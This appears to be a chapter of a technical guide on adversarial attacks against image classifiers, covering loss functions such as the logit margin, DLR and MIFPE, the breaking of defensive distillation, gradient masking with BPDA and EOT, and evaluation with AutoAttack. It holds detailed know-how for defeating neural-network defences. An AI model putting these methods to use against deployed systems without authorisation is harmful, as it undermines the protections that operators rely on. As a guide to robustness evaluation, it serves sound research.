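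On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack reached its target class on 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. The original JSMA had succeeded on 0.45% of attempts. On an undistilled network, the modified attack succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels on average. This comparison gives no evidence that distillation adds robustness. It also doesn't show that distillation weakens a network, because Carlini and Wagner had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

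The division did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. One possible explanation is curvature, since FGSM uses the gradient at the original image for the whole step. Running the iterative sign method with the same division would test this, but they reported the result only for the single step.

The divisor also affects the direction of the gradient. If an attacker divides the logits (5, 3, 1, 0) by another 100, the three wrong classes get probabilities of 0.252, 0.247 and 0.244. The gradient then raises all three almost equally, although only the first is close to overtaking the correct class. The divisor has to be large enough to avoid the rounding problem without spending much of the step on classes that have little chance. No single value suits every image, because the size of a distilled network's logits varies widely.

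### Seven objectives compared

Another option is to compute the loss from the logits, without the softmax. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for their L2 attack, each designed to be zero or less once the network outputs the target class t. They used 1,000 random instances and searched for the best penalty constant c separately for each. The ranking was the same on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they published only the MNIST figures. The table gives the success rate and the average L2 distance of successful attacks, both with the tanh change of variables. Softplus(a) means log(1 + exp(a)).

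| Objective | Formula | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | J(x′, t) − 1 | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f₂ | max(0, max_{i≠t} p_i − p_t) | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f₃ | softplus(max_{i≠t} p_i − p_t) − log 2 | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f₄ | max(0, 0.5 − p_t) | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f₅ | −log(2p_t) | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
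| f₆ | max(0, max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t) | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f₇ | softplus(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t) − log 2 | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

Two of these formulas correct misprints in the paper, which gives f₁ as −J(x′, t) + 1 and f₅ as −log(2p_t − 2). The printed f₁ would drive the image away from its target, and the printed f₅ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The corrected f₁ and f₅ differ only by a constant, so their gradients should be identical. Their results differ, so the code must have treated them differently, perhaps by stopping f₅ at zero.

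The objectives f₂ and f₆ provide the cleanest comparison because they apply the same formula, f₂ to probabilities and f₆ to logits. For random targets, f₂ succeeded on 44% of instances and f₆ on all of them. The average distances for f₂, f₃ and f₄ on the hardest targets are misleadingly short because they exclude the many failures.

Carlini and Wagner chose f₆ for their attacks. In their table, the cross-entropy objective f₁ always succeeded, though at larger distances than f₆, while f₂, f₃ and f₄ often failed. The table therefore does not support their claim that cross-entropy is the worst of the seven objectives.

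### A constant that suits no stage of the search

Carlini and Wagner use the penalty constant c, which weights the objective against the distance, to explain why some objectives work poorly. The image leaves its starting point only if c times the objective's slope outweighs the distance term, so c must exceed 1 divided by that slope. A good objective therefore has about the same slope throughout the search.

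The target logit changed almost linearly along a straight line from original images to adversarial ones, with a correlation above 0.9. The target probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, almost flat near the original image and steep near the boundary. The next table shows this for two classes. The gap is the true-class logit minus the target logit, and each entry is the size of the objective's slope with respect to the gap.

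| Gap | Logit margin (f₆) | 0.5 − p_t (f₄) | Cross-entropy of the true class | Cross-entropy of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.999 |
| just above 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With f₄, c has to exceed a million before the image moves at all, and in their tests the average c was about 10⁶. By the time the image reaches the boundary, the same c is about 300,000 times too large, so the optimiser keeps moving the image toward the target and the distance term has almost no effect. With the logit margin, one value of c works throughout.

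The account applies less well to cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial image. The first value matches the gradient of the true-class loss at a gap of about 14. But a targeted attack lowers the target-class loss, whose slope is already near its maximum at the start. This would explain why f₅, which equals the target-class loss up to a constant, gave distances within 7% of those for f₆.

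This argument applies to minimum-distortion attacks rather than sign attacks, which have no constant c and use only the sign of the gradient, removing its length. A loss built from logits helps a sign attack because it avoids rounding and its gradient may point in a better direction.

### The confidence parameter

In their finished attacks, Carlini and Wagner replace the zero in f₆ with a number −κ:

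f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ )

The parameter κ (kappa) sets how far the target logit must lead the next-highest logit before the objective stops rewarding a larger lead. With κ = 0, the attack stops once the two logits are equal, which leaves the image at the decision boundary, while with κ = 20 it continues until the lead is 20. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, explain that without this limit the optimiser would keep making the target class more likely, when the attacker only wants the nearest image that the network misclassifies.

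A larger κ moves the image somewhat farther from the original but makes it more likely to survive rounding or fool a second network. The effect of a given κ depends on the scale of the logits. If distillation at T = 100 makes a network's logits 100 times larger, a lead of 20 on that network is equivalent to a lead of 0.2 on an undistilled one.

### The sign step with a margin loss

A fixed-budget attack has no distance to minimise, so it can leave out κ and simply maximise the margin. The untargeted margin loss is

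M(x′, y) = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

It is positive exactly when the image is misclassified. If j is the wrong class with the largest logit, its gradient is ∇z_j − ∇z_y, and the iteration becomes

x′ = P( x′ + α · sign(∇z_j − ∇z_y) )

where P again stands for the two clips. The code has to find j again at every step, because another class may have taken the lead. For a target class t, the attacker maximises z_t − max_{i≠t} z_i instead:

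x′ = P( x′ + α · sign(∇z_t − ∇z_k) )

Here k is the class other than t with the largest logit, which is usually the true class at first. Both the untargeted and targeted attacks add the signed gradient step to the image, because the targeted margin increases as the image gets closer to being classified as t.

Computing the gradient of the difference between two logits takes one backward pass, so a step takes about as much computation as with cross-entropy. The code must use the logits from before the softmax. If the model returns probabilities, the same line of code computes the margin between probabilities, as in f₂, and that margin saturates.

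The margin also makes it easier to choose the best image from a run. The image with the highest cross-entropy can still have the right label, but if any image in the run is misclassified, the one with the highest margin is too. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD, Liu and colleagues found 190 images where a margin attack fooled the network and PGD with cross-entropy did not. Yet PGD's failed versions of those images had a cross-entropy loss 0.105 higher on average than the margin attack's successful ones. PGD had raised its loss, but the loss was a poor guide to the label. Rounding is unlikely to explain these failures, since the losses are well above zero.

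### The defeat of defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner ran their L0, L2 and L-infinity attacks, all using f₆, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks distilled at T = 100. The attacks succeeded on every image for the easiest, random and hardest targets. A minimum-distortion attack with no distance limit can also succeed on a robust network, so the distances are stronger evidence than the success rate. The table gives the average distances for random targets.

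| Distance | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

On MNIST, distillation increased the distances by 13% to 25%. The average L-infinity distance of 0.18 is well below the budget of 0.3 at which FGSM had succeeded on fewer than 1.5% of images. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds "almost no value". That is a little too strong for CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L-infinity distances rose by about 80%, but the L-infinity distance of 0.023 is still about six grey levels, less than the usual budget of eight.

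The paper's average L-infinity distance of 0.002 for the easiest CIFAR-10 targets on the distilled network looks wrong. The corresponding distance on the undistilled network is 0.0092, and every other distance increased with distillation. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images to whole grey levels, so the smallest possible change is 0.0039. An average of 0.002 would require nearly half the images to need no change, which is implausible for a network with roughly 80% accuracy. The figure is probably a misprint and should not count as evidence that distillation weakens a network.

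They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success fell quickly as the temperature rose, as in the original tests. But the average distance from the original images to the misclassified ones found by the L2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

### The difference of logits ratio

Multiplying all the logits by a constant multiplies the margin loss too. Croce and Hein point out that a defender could in principle exploit this with an extreme rescaling. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by another gap between logits:

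DLR(x′, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) is the largest logit, z_(3) the third largest, and so on. For a correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0. It is positive only for a misclassified one. The targeted form is

DLR_t(x′, y) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The denominator averages two logits because the target may itself be the third-ranked class. In that case, with the first denominator, the loss would be constant at −1, so its gradient would be zero.

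The table below gives the losses for the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), where the first class is the true class and the second is the target. The last column gives the weight on the gradient of each logit.

| Loss | Value at (5, 3, 1, 0) | Value at (500, 300, 100, 0) | Weights at (5, 3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.149 | 0 in 32-bit numbers | −0.138, 0.117, 0.016, 0.006 |
| Margin | −2 | −200 | −1, 1, 0, 0 |
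| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.125, 0.25, −0.125, 0 |
| Targeted DLR | −0.444 | −0.444 | −0.123, 0.222, −0.049, −0.049 |

A sign step ignores any constant scale, so DLR's invariance to rescaling the logits gives it little advantage over the margin loss. Rescaling could stop a margin attack only if it pushed the numbers outside the range the computer can represent, which would take factors far greater than those distillation produces.

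Any other benefit of DLR for a sign attack must come from the direction of its gradient. The margin raises the runner-up and lowers the true class with equal weight, while DLR puts twice as much weight on raising the runner-up as on lowering the true class. DLR also pushes down the third class, which cross-entropy pushes up.

DLR needs at least three classes, and its targeted form needs four. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), Auto-PGD with cross-entropy did not bring one model's accuracy to zero, even with a budget of 255/255 and extensive tuning. That budget allows any image, so the failure came from the attack. The researchers then switched to what they call a modified DLR loss, which has no denominator and is therefore just the margin loss.

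### How much the loss matters

The table gives the average robust accuracy of Croce and Hein's 43 defended networks under Auto-PGD and under the best fixed setting of PGD, which used momentum and a step of ε/4. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed PGD setting | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

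Switching from cross-entropy to a margin loss lowered average accuracy by more than four points, while switching from fixed steps to Auto-PGD lowered it by one or two. Changing the loss is therefore the better choice for an evaluator with time for only one improvement.

The gain from using DLR instead of cross-entropy varies widely between networks. A network that Pang and colleagues trained with a replacement for the usual softmax cross-entropy loss kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but only 0.49% with DLR. That network and the one from Atzmon and colleagues, whose gradients were almost all zero, account for about half of Auto-PGD's average gain from DLR. On many other networks, the choice of loss changes accuracy by at most a few percentage points, and cross-entropy sometimes gives the stronger attack. For example, Auto-PGD left the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues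 with 44.75% accuracy using cross-entropy and 46.03% using untargeted DLR.

The margin and DLR losses were about equally strong with fixed steps. But on individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, so Croce and Hein consider DLR the more stable choice. For L2 attacks, they found only small differences between the losses.

Cross-entropy also has an advantage on randomised defences, which can give the same image different labels on different runs. An image just past the boundary may be classified correctly on the next run. Cross-entropy keeps lowering the true class's probability after the label changes, which makes the error more likely to recur. In all nine tests of randomised networks, Auto-PGD left lower accuracy with cross-entropy than with DLR, for example 11.69% against 15.88%. Six of the tests, including this one, used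 networks whose random component had little influence, and Croce and Hein attacked these without averaging gradients. In the other three, they averaged 20 gradient computations at each step, and cross-entropy's advantage was smaller, between 0.6 and 2.8 points.

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) similarly found that, among single losses, the margin was the most reliable on average but sometimes worse than cross-entropy. Every combination that switched partway through a run between cross-entropy and the margin, DLR or both was stronger than PGD with any one of its component losses.

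### One wrong class at a time

An untargeted loss usually steers the attack towards the incorrect class with the highest score, but the class that scores highest at the start may be unreachable within the budget. Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack instead targets a different class t in each restart and maximises z_t − z_y. Once this difference is positive, the true class no longer has the largest logit, so the image is misclassified even if the network outputs a class other than t.

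When the logits are linear in the pixel values, the sign attack is exact for each target, so targeting each wrong class in turn finds a misclassified image whenever one exists. Untargeted PGD can still miss it. Gowal and colleagues constructed two examples in which PGD with two random restarts succeeded 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. MultiTargeted succeeded every time in the first.

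Croce and Hein divide a fixed number of restarts among the classes to keep the comparison fair. With 20 restarts and nine wrong classes, each class gets two. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes, and even one run per class would take far too long, so they target only nine. This lowered accuracy on one ImageNet network to 27.7%, compared with 32.0% after five untargeted runs.

Their targeted version of Auto-PGD, with the targeted DLR loss, was also the most dependable attack in their main evaluation. It was less than 12 points behind the best attack on every network, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

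### The defenders' second version

The designers of defensive distillation accepted that attacks had defeated it and revised the method. Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, removed the high temperature, the source of the rounding problem, and kept both networks at T = 1. The new version works as follows:

1. Train the first network on ordinary labels.
2. Run it 20 times on each training image with dropout, which switches off random units, and measure how much the logits vary.
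3. Give each image a new label that divides the probability between its correct class and an extra outlier class. The more the logits vary, the larger the outlier's share.
4. Train the second network on these labels, with an added penalty based on the margin between the correct class and the other real classes.

In the main setting, the image with the greatest variation gets a label of 0.1 for its correct class and 0.9 for the outlier class. An image with half as much variation gets 0.55 and 0.45. The network can then resist an attack either by classifying the image correctly or by rejecting it as an outlier.

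On clean MNIST digits, the defended network was 97.28% accurate, compared with 98.41% for an undefended one, and it rejected fewer than 1% of them. The undefended network misclassified 90.8% of images from the fast gradient method, 92.2% from JSMA and 96.0% from an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's. The defended network corrected or rejected a large fraction of the fast-gradient and JSMA images when the L2 change was below 4. When the change was above about 5, the attacks began to alter the digit itself. The optimisation attack still succeeded against the defended network with κ between 2 and 2.5.

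Papernot and McDaniel also attacked the network with images computed on other networks, and the error rates were similar to those in the white-box tests. They take this as a sign that the new version is less prone to gradient masking, but they tested it only on MNIST and call the evidence preliminary. They did not test an iterative sign attack, so the results provide little evidence about robustness within an L-infinity budget.

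In their 2017 study of detection methods, Carlini and Wagner tested a related defence by Grosse and colleagues, which also adds an extra class for adversarial images but trains it on attacked examples. On MNIST, the defence caught 98.5% of images made by an attacker who did not know about the extra class, but it was ineffective when Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network directly. An extra class alone therefore gives little protection against an attacker who knows about it, though this result doesn't establish whether extended distillation, which trains its outlier class differently, also fails.

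### Newer losses

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-Point Errors*, went back to the idea of dividing the logits and found a divisor for each image. Their MIFPE loss is the cross-entropy of rescaled logits:

MIFPE(z, y) = J(T·z/Δ, y), with Δ = z_(1) − z_(2) and T = 1

The code recomputes Δ at every step but treats it as a constant when it takes the gradient. After the division, the two largest logits are always exactly 1 apart, so the softmax cannot saturate. For example, the logits (5, 3, 1, 0) and (500, 300, 100, 0) both become (2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0). The weights on the four logits in the gradient are then −0.369, 0.232, 0.085 and 0.052, up to a common factor. Like the margin, MIFPE avoids the rounding problem, but it still gives some weight to the other wrong classes.

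Yu and colleagues replaced the fixed T = 1 with a value that they recompute before each step. Until the attack succeeds, they choose the T that maximises T(1 − p_(1)), where p_(1) is the largest rescaled probability, because this minimises their upper bound on the relative rounding error. For the example logits, the best T is about 1.08, which raises T(1 − p_(1)) by less than 0.5% over T = 1. The new version, T-MIFPE, also gained little over MIFPE, lowering robust accuracy by at most 0.19 points more on the 30 networks in their table.

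Each loss was run for 100 steps with momentum and a shrinking step size. The table shows robust accuracy on four CIFAR-10 networks. The last column comes from AutoAttack, which takes at least 4,900 steps per image.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
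| Neural level sets (Atzmon and colleagues) | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

MIFPE came within half a point of AutoAttack on three of these networks, with about a fiftieth of the steps. Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller rounding errors. That explains the result for neural level sets, but the margin loss also avoids these errors because it has no exponentials. When MIFPE beats the margin loss by more than two points, as it does on the network with fast adversarial training, the direction of the gradient is a more likely reason. Changing the loss was not enough on the network with MMA training, where every version left accuracy at least seven points too high.

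The table from Yu and colleagues also includes GAMA, an attack by Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues. GAMA adds a relaxation term to the margin loss that uses the network's output on the clean image to find better gradient directions. It was nearly as strong as MIFPE on most of the L-infinity networks, leaving 53.38% accuracy on TRADES, and slightly stronger on two ImageNet networks. On the saturated neural level sets network it left 79.69% accuracy, doing no better than an attack using cross-entropy.

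SDM, a 2026 attack by Liu and colleagues, divides the run into stages with different losses. The first stage lowers the true class's probability. Later stages raise the leading wrong class relative to the true one, while pushing down the second-largest probability, then the third, and so on. With 500 steps on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 trained against PGD, SDM succeeded on 58.79% of images, compared with 56.55% for PGD with cross-entropy, 56.28% for the margin attack and 57.28% for Auto-PGD.

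Much of this gain is available without a new loss. PGD and the margin attack had almost the same success rate, but PGD fooled the network on 1.84% of images that the margin attack missed, and the margin attack fooled it on 1.57% that PGD missed. At least one of the two attacks succeeded on 58.12% of images, which is close to SDM's result, though running both takes twice as many steps. Liu and colleagues state that SDM was best at every budget, but in their own figures Auto-PGD was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 16/255 and above. SDM also computes its losses from probabilities, so it can stall on a distilled network for the same reason cross-entropy does.

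### Which loss to try first

For an untargeted sign attack on a network with fixed weights and no randomness, a sensible order is:

1. Run the margin loss on the logits. It takes one line of code, has no temperature to set and works at any ordinary logit scale.
2. Run cross-entropy with the logits divided by the gap between the top two, as in MIFPE. Count an image as misclassified if either run fools the network.
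3. Spend the remaining computation on targeted runs, one for each wrong class or for the nine with the highest logits. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss is a well-tested choice.

With only two classes, the third step adds nothing, because the margin already targets the only wrong class. Against a randomised defence, cross-entropy with averaged gradients should come first. For a minimum-distortion attack, the logit margin with κ = 0 is the natural starting point, and a larger κ is worth trying if the result has to stay misclassified after rounding.

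## Judging whether a failed attack means a robust model

An attack that makes a network mislabel an image proves a weakness, because anyone can give the altered image to the network and see the wrong label. A failed attack proves much less, since another attack may succeed on the same image within the same budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

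If a network still classifies 60 of 100 images correctly under an attack, its true robust accuracy on those images is at most 60%, and further attacks can only lower that bound. The evaluator should combine attacks image by image, counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. If two attacks each fool the network on 40 images, and 20 of those images are the same, together they fool it on 60, so the bound is 40%.

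A model's accuracy under attack can be a very loose upper bound on its robust accuracy. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) attacked a defensively distilled network with two versions of Auto-PGD on 100 images. The network kept 99% accuracy against the version using cross-entropy loss and 0% against the version using the DLR loss.

### Six checks, in order

The cheapest checks come first, because there is little point in running a long attack on a network whose gradients are all zero.

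| Check | Bad result | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Count the gradient entries that are exactly zero | Nearly all are zero, or the computation returns an error | Compute the loss from the logits, and find a substitute gradient for any operation without a usable slope |
| Plot the loss at every step | It is still rising at the end, or it jumps up and down | Add steps if it is rising; shrink the steps or average several gradients if it is jumping |
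| Raise epsilon until the attacker may submit any image | Accuracy levels off above zero | Change the loss or the starting point |
| Compare many steps with one | FGSM fools more images than PGD | Change the step size and add random starts |
| Compare with gradient-free attacks and transferred images | They fool many images that PGD misses | Look for the operation that spoils the gradients, and attack around it |
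| Add steps and restarts, and try other losses | Accuracy keeps falling | Continue until it settles, and count every image that any run fooled |

The first check by Pintor and colleagues tests ten images and raises an alarm if the whole gradient is zero for any of them. A sign attack is also weaker when only some gradient entries are zero, because it leaves the corresponding pixels unchanged. A few zeros are normal in a ReLU network, where all the units that respond to a pixel may be inactive.

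For the loss curve, they track the best loss so far and measure the share of the total improvement that came in the last ten steps. They take a share of 1% or more as a sign that the attack has not finished. If the loss rose from 0.2 to 1.2 and the last ten steps contributed 0.05, the share is 5%, which is above that threshold. When the loss jumps between steps, it is also important to save the best image. On a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, the original PGD code found a misclassified image and then discarded it in 23% of cases.

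A flat loss curve means only that the search has stopped improving. Durgule found that the number of steps before the label changed separated weaker from stronger networks more clearly than either the loss curve or the angle between successive gradients.

The large-budget check works because the correct result is known in advance. At an epsilon of 1 on the 0 to 1 scale, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to zero. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of Auto-PGD with no distance limit on six published defences, and each version failed on two to ten of the ten images they tried. They call all six evaluations unreliable.

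An attack that gets stuck at an unlimited budget may still work well at 8/255. The defence by Carmon and colleagues failed the unlimited-budget check on three or four images, yet when Croce and Hein attacked it at 8/255, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy came within about two points of their strongest result. The defence by Ding and colleagues failed the check on only two images, but the same attack fell almost nine points short. An evaluator should try other attacks after a failed check, but should not use the check to estimate the size of the error.

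PGD should never do worse than FGSM, since an attacker can always take a full-sized first step and keep the result. If PGD does worse, its steps are too small or it is stuck at a poor local maximum.

Gradient-free attacks have less information than white-box ones, so they should do worse. Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 or more random points within the budget, none of which should be misclassified if a gradient attack found no misclassified image there. If a gradient-free attack does even slightly better than the gradient attack, the gradient attack is missing some adversarial images. Square Attack, which alters randomly placed squares and keeps the changes that help, beat Auto-PGD by two percentage points on the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. Auto-PGD had therefore overestimated that network's robust accuracy by at least that much.

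### Three ways a defence can spoil its gradients

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows directly from a defence's design. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets the designers had set.

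**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, either because an operation has no useful slope or because of numerical error, as can happen with a distilled network. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in the value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the slope is zero.

The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the forward pass through the real defence but uses a smooth substitute for the troublesome operation on the backward pass. If a defence g changes the image only slightly before the classifier f receives it, the simplest substitute is the identity:

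∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x)

Suppose a defence rounds pixel values to multiples of 16 before classification, so that 131.4 becomes 128. The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 128 and applies the step to 131.4, treating the rounding as the identity function. The attacker should make this substitution only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the preprocessing in the forward pass too, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

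**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. A single gradient reflects one random outcome, which may not occur again, so the attacker averages the gradient over many outcomes at every step. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If the gradient at one pixel averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, and the variation is normal, a single run gives the right sign about 63% of the time, and the average of 20 runs does so about 93% of the time.

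Pintor and colleagues detect this problem by measuring the loss at 100 points within 0.001 of the image. They flag it if the loss at these points differs from the loss at the image by an average of 10% or more. The same test also flags networks that have no randomness but whose loss is extremely rough, and averaging the gradient over nearby points helps with those networks too.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence repeats a computation many times before classifying the image. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the repetitions, so a hundred slopes of 0.5 give about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred slopes of 1.5 give about 4 × 10¹⁷. The attacker can sometimes avoid the loop by writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the defence leaves unchanged, and optimising z. The attacker can also use BPDA.

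The table gives accuracy under the strongest attack the designers had tried, and then under the new one.

| Defence | Problem | Designers' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations such as quilting, ImageNet | Shattered and stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
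| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

For random resizing, the new attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. The defence's designers had considered an attack over many random choices and dismissed it as computationally impossible. Defense-GAN was the only defence that was partly rather than fully broken, and it kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on images transferred from another network, which should have been a warning that the white-box attack was weak. The new attack reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what the same adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

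The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not meaningfully reduce the accuracy claimed for either. Those claims were modest, though. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and the other network kept about 15% at half that budget.

### Carrying images from an undefended network to a distilled one

Transferred images are useful because the attacker needs no gradients from the defended network. The study that defeated defensive distillation included such a test on MNIST. The researchers made images with the L2 attack on an undefended network and varied the confidence parameter κ from 0 to 40.

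"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" first tests whether adversarial images made for one undefended network also fool a second, with each network trained on half of the data. The transfer rate rose steadily until κ, the attack's confidence parameter, reached about 20, and then stayed close to 100%. With a second network distilled at a temperature of 100, the images still transferred, but the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

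Distillation therefore made transfer harder without preventing it. The result does not measure robust accuracy, because the L2 attack has no distance limit. An evaluator with an L-infinity budget should run the sign attack on an undefended network with the same architecture and keep raising the margin after the label changes, while keeping the images within epsilon of the originals. If these images fool the defended network more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack is failing. If few of them transfer, the defended network may be robust, or the two networks may have different weaknesses.

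### AutoAttack

Evaluators often run too few kinds of attack, or tune them badly. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to run without any tuning. It combines four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. The targeted version of FAB, with the same nine classes and number of steps.
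4. Square Attack, for one run of 5,000 queries.

In 2020, Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 networks without randomness, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. AutoAttack also gave lower figures in all nine tests of randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

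The next table shows why the combination matters. Each figure is accuracy in per cent, and the lowest is the best estimate.

| Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, CIFAR-10 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
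| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Pang and colleagues' loss, CIFAR-10 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| PGD-trained, MNIST | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other, and Square Attack is clearly weaker, as expected. The results on k-winners-take-all clearly show gradient masking. Square Attack beats every gradient attack by more than 11 points, and FAB does not fool the network on any additional images.

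### What a fixed set of attacks can miss

AutoAttack does not adapt to the defence, so testing a defence with an unusual component may require an attack designed for it. Pintor and colleagues compared Auto-PGD with tailored attacks on defences that other researchers had already broken. The table gives accuracy on 100 images.

| Defence | Original test | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Tailored attack |
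|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Detector of attacked images | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Extra class for rejected images | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The tailored attack on k-winners-take-all averaged the gradient over 2,000 nearby points. Auto-PGD had no gradient to follow through JPEG compression, so the team ran it on the network without compression and tested the resulting images on the network with compression, where most failed. The tailored attack on this defense used BPDA instead. The DLR loss did badly on the network with a rejection class because the logits were almost equal, which made the loss's denominator extremely small.

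The comparison covers only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the full set might have done better, especially because it includes Square Attack. Even so, differences of 12 to 50 points are too large to ignore, and an evaluator who knows that a defence compresses or randomises its input has no reason to leave that knowledge out of the attack.

Croce and Hein write that AutoAttack is not the ultimate attack and should become "the minimal test for any new defense". Its software now prints a warning when it detects randomness or zero gradients, to signal that the user should test further. Pintor and colleagues similarly caution that a test that raises none of their alarms has ruled out only the failures those alarms are designed to detect.

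### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 186 networks listed on RobustBench in July 2026. The table covers the three L-infinity rankings.

| Dataset | Epsilon | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that network | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
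| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 46.69% |

The best CIFAR-10 figure in Croce and Hein's 2020 test at this budget was 59.53%, so the record has since risen by almost 16 points. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 figures are not directly comparable because the ImageNet budget is half as large.

The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so unlisted networks may do better than these. The top three networks all use MeanSparse, which makes a trained network's internal features sparser. This added operation could interfere with gradients, so these networks are good candidates for BPDA and the other checks above.

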